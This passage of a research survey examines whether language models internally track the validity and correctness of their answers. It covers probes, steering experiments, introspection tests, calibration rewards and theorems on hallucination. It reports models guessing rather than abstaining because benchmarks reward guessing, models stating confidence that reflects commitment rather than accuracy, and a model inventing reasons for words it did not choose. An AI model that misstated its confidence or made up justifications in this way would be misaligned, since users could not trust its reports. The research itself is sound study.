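Very small models can fail such tests completely while their hidden states still separate valid from invalid conclusions. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 600 arguments, each once with its correct conclusion and once with a conclusion altered so that it no longer followed. The model answered "YES" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and each test used a structure the probe had not been trained on.

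Most of this information was also present in the model's output. The model scores "YES" and "NO" before answering, and the difference between the two scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But "YES" always had the higher score. Suppose "YES" leads by 4 points for a valid conclusion and by 2 points for an invalid one. The model answers "YES" to both, although requiring a lead of 3 points would separate them. Villuri and colleagues fitted such a threshold, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, and a reasoning trace raised accuracy to 90%.

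For the 4-billion-parameter version, the probe scored 0.989, the difference between the output scores scored 0.979, and the model answered 93% of the questions correctly. However, the problem did not shrink steadily with size. The 8-billion-parameter version got only 84.8% right, mostly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Applying a fitted threshold to its output scores raised its accuracy to 94.2%. On a separate task about movement on a grid, a threshold raised the 1.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

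*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in a model with 9 billion parameters, so small size is not the only cause. The model answered "yes" to nearly every question about short chains of relations, but probes could read the right answer from its hidden states with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00. The researchers also examined pairs of equivalent problems to which the model gave conflicting answers. Copying late hidden states from one run into the other often restored the first answer. When the problems used invented words, a probe scored only 0.68 on reworded versions, compared with 0.615 when the labels were shuffled. The information seems to depend heavily on familiar vocabulary.

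#### Controls for wording

A probe may appear to detect validity when it is really detecting a feature of the wording. In the test with 1,200 questions, for example, most of the altered conclusions had gained or lost a negation, and a negated conclusion may just sound less natural. Villuri and colleagues ran several checks:

| What the predictor could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words shared by the premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
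| Hidden states, with the premises removed | 0.817 |
| Hidden states, with another argument's premises | 0.828 |
| Hidden states, with the right premises | 0.962 |

Much of the signal therefore comes from the conclusion alone. For negated conclusions, the probe reached 0.933 without the premises. The best evidence of a logical judgment comes from conclusions that swap two roles but use the same words, as in "the editor thanked the author" and "the author thanked the editor". On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. There were only 46 such conclusions, so the 0.915 is less precise than the overall result.

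The wording of the grid task gave no clues to the answer, because the conclusion gave only a final position and each wrong position was the correct one for another question. The probe for the smallest model reached 0.704 on questions with two or three moves but 0.581 on those with four to six, where the output scores were also close to chance. The model's states contained an answer only when the model could partly work it out.

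Researchers can also balance the wording from the start. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) does this with 10,720 short arguments. Take the rule "If it rained, the street is wet":

| Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| It rained | The street is wet | Yes |
| The street is not wet | It did not rain | Yes |
| It did not rain | The street is not wet | No |
| The street is wet | It rained | No |

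Half of the negative conclusions and half of the positive ones are valid, so a probe that only detected the word "not" would be right half the time.

Balanced data matters because a probe's accuracy doesn't show what else it responds to. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to read a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service, using reviews where opinions of the food and service agreed 90% of the time. He then changed only the opinion of the food. Among probes of equivalent accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, this moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. The systematic shift mostly disappeared when food and service were uncorrelated in the training data. Klein did not study logic, but a validity probe could similarly respond to plausibility as well as validity if the valid conclusions in its training data were mostly plausible.

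A probe meant to detect a logical relation may instead detect which answer the model is about to give. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about its probes, which were trained to separate correct judgments from wrong ones in models that recognised most valid inferences but missed almost all contradictions. If the model always answers "YES", the probe cannot rely on the answer, because it is the same for valid and invalid conclusions.

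In these experiments the model is given the conclusion, which makes the task easier than monitoring an argument while writing it. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, and trained probes on the hidden states to predict which were correct. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether the sentence was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the text features were clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818 for the hidden states under strict marking. The models often failed by writing fragments, so the error was visible in the text. The hidden states may also have contained information about validity, but this test could not show that.

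### Proofs checked by a computer

The longest consistent arguments that AI systems produce are mathematical proofs. Many are written in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and their proofs formally. A small program checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

An early example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, which checked every step. A system built around a language model can therefore produce a long argument whose steps are all consistent with one another.

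Such a proof is weaker evidence of how well the model itself tracks consistency, because the system can make many attempts and the checker identifies the faulty ones. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 500 independent attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time, even if the model cannot predict which attempts will succeed.

But repeated attempts alone would not be enough for a long proof. If a model got each of 1,000 steps right 99% of the time, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be free of errors. Dividing the proof into parts and checking each one separately makes the task far easier, because the model can fix a faulty part and keep the rest. The model still has to write steps that are usually right and make use of the error messages. The share of its first drafts that passed would be better evidence than the finished proof of what it can track unaided.

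Lean also provides a counterexample to the argument from Gödel's theorem. Its logic includes arithmetic, so if that logic is consistent, Lean cannot prove that it is. Lean can still check any particular proof, however long. Ordinary prose has no comparable checker, and even in mathematics someone must confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Both difficulties come from connecting language to logic, which Gödel's theorem is not about.

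## Whether models act on and report what their states contain

On the logic questions, Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" 1,200 times, although a probe on its hidden states could separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. Information can be present in a model's states without changing what the model writes.

A hidden state can contain information about errors that the model doesn't use. Suppose, as a toy example, that the state consists of two numbers, a and b, and b is high whenever the coming answer is wrong. The model computes the score for "Paris" as 2a and the score for "Lyon" as a. A probe could predict every error from b, but the model would write the same text whatever the value of b. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and later layers can fail to use some of what earlier layers computed. The unused information may just be a by-product of representing the question in detail,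 since the question often indicates whether the answer will be wrong.

To find out whether a model uses b, researchers change b by pushing the model's states and see whether the output changes. A push of the same size in a random direction should have less effect, and reversing the push should reverse the result. The push should also keep the states within their usual range, because a very large one can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to b. Pushing can fail even when the probe is good, as Kirin's failed attempts to improve answers showed.

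### Familiar names and refusals

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what determines whether a model answers. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's computation using 30 million features, components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or an apology. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. The resulting diagram describes the replacement model, so they tested whether it also held for Claude by changing the same features in Claude itself.

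They compared two questions, which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude answered "Basketball" to the first and apologised that it had no record of the second man. The diagrams suggest the following process:

1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Refusal is therefore the default.
2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
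3. If the model recognises the name, "known answer" features become active and suppress both groups.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the features for the person and the topic determine the answer.

Michael Batkin's name does not trigger step 3, so Claude apologises. This mechanism can fail because step 3 responds to a familiar name, even when Claude lacks the particular fact needed for a correct answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Claude seems to have recognised Karpathy, suppressed its refusal, and guessed a paper that fitted his field. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

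Changing the features mostly had the expected effects:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" | Eventually refuses |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes writes words such as "Hypothetical" |
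| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unfamiliar name" | Does not refuse |

The last result does not fit the account, since strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features should have led to a refusal. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all the paper's topics, and they published the successes. The results therefore show that this mechanism exists in one model, but not how many of that model's false answers it explains.

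Similar evidence from other models supports the central idea. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) found directions in a model's internal states for known and unknown entities. These directions could be used to make the model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent details about ones it didn't. They were found with a tool trained on the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the base model could already recognise familiar names and that chat training connected this ability to refusal.

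In these cases, the model acts on information in its states, but that information is about how familiar a name is. Familiarity is a reasonable sign that the model can answer correctly, but it fails on well-known subjects, where Cheang and colleagues found the errors that are hardest to detect.

### Refusing or inventing

Some models, such as Qwen3-1.7B, normally attempt an answer rather than refuse. In Kazei's tests, Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about events after its training data ended. Of the questions of this kind that each model failed to answer correctly, Qwen3-1.7B refused about a third and Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5%.

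Qwen's hidden states contain information about whether it will refuse, but little about correctness beyond what the question already reveals. To test whether the refusal signal affects behaviour, Kazei pushed the hidden state once, just before the first token of the answer. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind, with the size of the push relative to the average size of the state:

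| Response without a push | Pushed away from refusal (1.2×) | Pushed towards refusal (0.9×) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 10% refusals | 30% refusals |
| Refusal | 17% refusals, 77% wrong answers | 100% refusals |
| Correct answer | 93% still correct | 57% still correct |

Pushing the model away from refusal mostly turned its refusals into false answers, so it had rarely refused questions it could have answered correctly. Almost all of its correct answers stayed correct under the same push.

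The push towards refusal made 97% of the wrong answers open like a refusal, but in most cases the model went on to give an answer. The opening was usually "As", the first word of Qwen's standard phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", but an opening such as "As of 2024" can also lead into an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the usual opening, without changing its hidden state, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The direction therefore seems to control the first word, while ordinary prediction determines the words that follow.

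Kazei found no comparable direction for correctness. Pushing the states either way along the correctness probe's direction changed a few answers, mostly the same borderline ones, and there was no sign that it supplied missing facts. Kazei's explanation is that a model can always produce the opening of a refusal, while a correct answer requires a specific fact.

Kazei argues that a model's states must contain its decision to refuse, but need not contain whether its answer is right. This explains why probes can detect refusals, but it also makes that result less impressive. Under greedy decoding, the last hidden state before the answer determines the first token. If refusals nearly always begin with "As", a probe on that state can detect them just by detecting the coming word, whether or not the model has assessed what it knows.

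The argument also does not show that a model cannot represent correctness. When Kazei left out the refusals, the states of Llama 3.2 3B still improved predictions of correctness by 18 to 21 points on two trivia datasets. Training may lead a model to represent something closely related to whether its answer is right, although the model does not have to represent correctness itself.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

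A model that cannot check its answer against the world can still abstain when its confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models do this. They asked four models 1,000 four-option factual questions, measured the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, and then asked again with a fifth option to abstain.

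GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second much better than the difficulty of the question did. Abstaining reduced its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions. But it also reduced its correct answers from 63.7% to 30.0%, so accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69.1%.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose hidden states they could change. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, and subtracted the average state of the second group from that of the first. Because all 50 answers were correct, the resulting direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then pushed the states along it on 500 other questions:

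| Push | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | – |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

The direction clearly affects whether the model answers. However, Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstain option. The direction therefore partly represents a tendency to choose "abstain", and pushing along it should change how often the model abstains. In a statistical analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but this has the same problem because the measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining.

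This confidence had little to do with whether the answers were right. When the push went from its strongest in one direction to its strongest in the other, the model answered an additional 59.5% of the questions, and about half of these additional answers were right. A probe on the states just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

The models could also follow an instruction to abstain below a stated level of confidence, though not precisely. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but when its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, when the instruction called for it to answer. Gemma mostly did not follow the original instruction, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

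#### What stated confidence measures

A model that writes "95%" appears to be estimating the chance that its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the figure mostly reflects how willing the model is to stand by the answer. In his experiment, a model answers a question and rates its confidence. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". He measured the difference

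gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

Stated confidence was a better guide to what a model would do than to whether it was right, with an average gap of 0.16 across eight models, including four with reasoning traces. For token probabilities, the gap was close to zero.

A positive gap alone does not show that stated confidence measures something other than truth. Suppose a model's confidence is a calibrated estimate of the chance that its answer is correct, and the model abstains whenever that estimate is below 60%. Its confidence then predicts every abstention but cannot predict correctness perfectly, because three in ten answers given with 70% confidence should be wrong.

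Kumaran addressed this with the four models that did not use reasoning traces. He removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could explain and tested the remainder. It predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, with a median of 0.49. If the remainder had been further evidence about whether the answer was true, it should have predicted both. This is good evidence for a separate component, although token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the evidence a model has, especially after a long reasoning trace.

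The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B showed the same contrast. Right after the model had answered, and before it learned that it could abstain, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. So most of this readiness to commit to an answer appears once the model has written it.

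Kumaran also pushed the states along the part of the confidence direction that did not overlap with the direction for token probability. Pushing towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with.

Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than chance, and every model abstained more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones. For the reasoning models, the difference ranged from about 5 to 26 percentage points. But a model can report its state fairly accurately and still mislead readers, if it reports its willingness to answer and they take that for the probability that the answer is right.

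### Reports of injected concepts

Testing whether a model reports its state accurately is hard when nobody knows exactly what that state contains. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by putting a known concept into the state. To obtain a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's hidden states for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's hidden states while asking it whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

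A model's report counted as introspection only if it was correct, depended on the injected state, and could not have been worked out from the model's own text. The model therefore had to detect the injection before mentioning the concept. A model that wrote about bread for several sentences and then concluded that it must be thinking about bread would fail.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. The injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. But performance depended on telling the model what to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave 2 responses out of 50 that suggested it had noticed the concept.

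#### Recognising its own output

A second experiment tested whether a model can tell its own words from words someone else has put in its reply. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Models usually replied that the word was an accident.

When he added the pattern for "bread" to the model's states before the inserted word, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern only after the inserted word did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word in its answer with a record of what it was about to write. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in other models.

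This is direct evidence that a model can use its earlier states to judge its own output. But the model is only checking whether it intended a word, and it usually does intend the words of a false answer. If Claude expected to name the wrong paper by Karpathy, that answer would pass this check.

#### Replications

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment in large open models and confirmed that models can notice an injection. However, the models could not reliably identify the injected concept and often guessed common words such as "apple".

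Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when models responded as the assistant they had been trained to be, so the researchers attribute the ability mainly to the training that follows basic text prediction. Lindsey had similarly found that base models' detection rates were no higher than their false alarm rates.

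Concept-injection experiments show that a model can report some information about its internal states. They do not show that it would notice a missing fact, because an injected concept is an artificial disturbance and a false answer need not cause anything similar. Models' poor estimates of their own answer length also suggest that much of the information probes can read from their states is unavailable for such reports.

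Researchers can also bypass the model's own report and have a second model describe its hidden states. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a baseline model that saw only the original text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the baseline and a describing model trained on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B both scored 0.64 on average. In further tests, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew, even when the model under study did not know it. Descriptions of hidden states, however fluent, therefore need the same kind of baseline as probes.

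### Training for calibrated confidence

Training can connect information in a model's states to its behaviour by rewarding the model for using it. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model gains nothing by stating its confidence accurately. In 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a different reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

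R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81.

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. Stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%. Since p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It cannot do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

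The reward is also higher when the model tells good answers from bad ones. If half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 50%, stating 70% for all of them is well calibrated on average and gives an expected reward of 0.49. Stating 90% for the first half and 50% for the second gives 0.53. The model can therefore increase its reward by using any information in its hidden states that helps separate the two groups.

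Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. The average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy hardly changed. On other datasets, the model trained with the new reward was better calibrated than the one trained with the ordinary reward, but less well calibrated than it was on HotpotQA.

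A model could become better calibrated without learning to read its own states. It could instead learn which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, or how to recognise weak reasoning in its own text. Any of these would help users, but they may transfer differently. A rule about types of question could fail on a new subject, where a signal that the model had failed to recall a fact might still work.

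Training also cannot separate answers that look the same to the model. Among the best-known subjects in the study by Cheang and colleagues, 52% of Llama's answers were correct and 14% were false answers based on a real association, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace. If the model could not distinguish these two groups, about 79% of their answers would be right, and the reward would teach it to state 79% confidence in every one. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but the false answers would look as reliable as the true ones. Cheang and colleagues' probes did find a slight difference between the groups, so training might do somewhat better. Their refusal training, however, missed most of these errors.

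## What this implies for hallucination

Neither a probe nor calibration training can remove an error that looks, in the model's states and text, the same as a correct answer. How an error looks depends largely on how it arose. Four causes account for most of the false statements in the experiments so far:

| Cause | Example | What an internal check could do |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | An invented birthday for a little-known person | Often detect the gap, but not fill it |
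| The model learned a false association | Chicago as Obama's birthplace | Detect little |
| The model knew the answer but did not produce it | "BMW" as the maker of the Volvo B58 | Sometimes pick out the right answer |
| The model carried on an early error | A false factorisation that supports an earlier "not prime" | Catch many of the false claims on review |

When a model has never learned a fact, its guesses often vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Comparing the attempts would have shown that the model was guessing. But no internal check could have supplied the right date, so the model could at best have declined to answer or searched for it.

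A false association leaves fewer signs of error, because the model recalls the wrong answer in much the same way as a right one. The same is true of falsehoods repeated in the training data, such as popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a myth from a thousand web pages will probably confirm it when checking it against its own knowledge. Correcting the myth takes outside evidence or further training. Kalai and colleagues note that further training does reduce misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

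If the model has the right answer but doesn't produce it, an internal check can replace the wrong answer with the right one. Sometimes the model only needs to do more work. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of its letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out in its reasoning trace and correctly counted one D.

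Errors that a model carries over from earlier in its answer are the easiest to catch, if the model reviews them. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when researchers asked about them separately. The causes of hallucination can also combine, as when a model guesses a birthday and then calculates an age from it.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Banerjee and colleagues base their case partly on what a model can know about its own output. Other theorems about hallucination have no such premise. The best known is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, who define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the output of a "ground truth" function f, which gives one correct answer to every prompt. Their proof uses the same kind of construction as Turing's:

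1. List the models, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and list all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Choose f so that f(s₀) differs from what h₀ answers to s₀, f(s₁) differs from what h₁ answers to s₁, and so on down the list.
3. Every model on the list then gets at least one prompt wrong.

The proof works for any list of models that a program can generate, including a list of all models that run within the usual time limits. In a stronger version, f(sᵢ) differs from the answers of models h₀ to hᵢ for every i, so each model is wrong about infinitely many prompts.

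Xu and colleagues assume that every model stops on every prompt, so their theorem doesn't depend on uncertainty about halting. It doesn't depend on a lack of self-knowledge either, because a model that could predict every word of its own answers would still be on the list of models, and f would still differ from it.

The proof's weak point is that f, the function that gives the correct answers, is constructed to contradict the models, whereas facts about capitals and birthdays are not. If the correct answer to every prompt were "Paris", a program that always printed "Paris" would never hallucinate. The theorem shows that no training procedure can succeed for every possible f, which leaves open how well models can do on the questions people ask. Under its definition, "I don't know" is also a hallucination wherever f gives a different answer.

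Suzuki and colleagues strengthen this result by proving that there is one fixed assignment of acceptable answers to prompts under which every computable model hallucinates on infinitely many prompts. But they also prove that training can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given enough correct training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long prompts tend to be.

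To see why this is possible, suppose only one prompt in a thousand is longer than 20 tokens. The shorter prompts are finite, so a model could in principle learn the answer to each one from examples. However, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about patterns in language or in the truth, so in the worst case the model may need far more data than anyone could collect. Their theorem shows that computability sets no minimum rate of hallucination, but not that developers have enough data to make the rate small.

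#### Detecting falsehoods and avoiding them

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, by Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), examines whether a separate program could detect a model's hallucinations. In their framework, the correct statements form a "language", and the detector has to work out from examples whether the model's outputs belong to it. They prove that this is equivalent to identifying the language, which is impossible for most collections of candidate languages if the detector sees only correct statements.

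Suppose the correct statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. A detector trained on every number up to 50 cannot determine whether 51 is false or just hasn't come up yet. A single labelled error, "51 is wrong", would show that the limit is 50.

If the detector also receives labelled errors, detection is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One method is to go through the candidates in order and adopt the first that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of the right one eventually contradicts a label, so the detector settles on the right one. Probes also rely on labelled errors. But the theorem gives no limit on how many labels a detector needs, and it assumes that the labels are correct.

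Avoiding falsehoods can be easier than detecting them. Suppose the correct statements are either all the whole numbers or only the even ones. A program can safely produce even numbers without determining which. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a theorem by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that generalises this idea. For any countable collection of possible languages, where a language is a set of correct statements, an algorithm given only correct examples can produce new correct statements and make only finitely many errors, even if it can never identify the language. So a model's inability to check its output does not by itself imply that it must produce falsehoods. But this kind of safety reduces breadth, because a program that produces only even numbers omits the odd ones even if they are correct.

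Panigrahi and colleagues then allow errors to continue forever at a limited rate. For example, a program that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only 1,000 in its first million steps. They prove that for every rate above zero, some collection of languages cannot be generated at a lower error rate. All such collections are uncountable, so they include languages that no computer program could recognise. We can therefore infer little from these minimum rates about how often a chatbot must get facts wrong.

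### Why training on true text still produces falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from conditions closer to real training. They study pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and assume that all the training text is true. Their main result connects producing true statements with judging whether statements are true.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. In an "Is it valid?" test, half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_IIV is the share of statements it misjudges, then the rate at which it generates errors satisfies

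err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives the accepted statements with their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model classifies them all as errors. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes err_IIV one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.73%.

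The result holds because both kinds of misjudgement lead the model to generate errors. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects true statements, it gives each of them too little probability, and when δ is small, most of the missing probability goes to errors.

Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated when δ is small. This condition is weaker than calibration of a model's stated confidence, because it compares only two totals at a single threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down by the same factor would bring the model closer to its training text, and training would tend to make that improvement. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match its training text badly.

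The cautious program that produces only even numbers is therefore not a counterexample, because a calibrated model has to produce odd numbers about as often as they occur in its training text. The theorem also doesn't require the model to be unaware of its errors. The "Is it valid?" test uses only the probabilities of whole statements, so the model's hidden states could contain better information about validity, which later training could use.

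#### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate on facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large sample concern people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of further mentions will concern people who are not in the sample. A calibrated model also produces birthdays for these people, and it can only guess them.

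With N training examples, the minimum error rate in the birthday case is, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18%. With a million examples it is less than 8%, so the common summary that such a model errs on at least 20% of birthdays is accurate only for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

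The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in training text. It fits less well with references to books and articles, which models often invent even though these too are usually repeated across websites. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from how the model represents information. Their extreme example is an old kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time when the two are equally common, however much text it was trained on.

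### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain where it would otherwise guess. According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

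Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of their earlier paper, tested both models with the plain questions and then with an instruction to guess:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
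| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini even though it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The table also contains evidence of tracking, since GPT-5-mini tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 6 percentage points. So it would have got only about 10% of these additional questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

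#### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model how a test scores errors. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

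They also tested a simple method of reducing errors. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows results on the plain SimpleQA questions for four models released in 2025. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
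| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method removed about two thirds of the errors for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model used the second answer to pick the better of the two.

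The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the agreement check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level.

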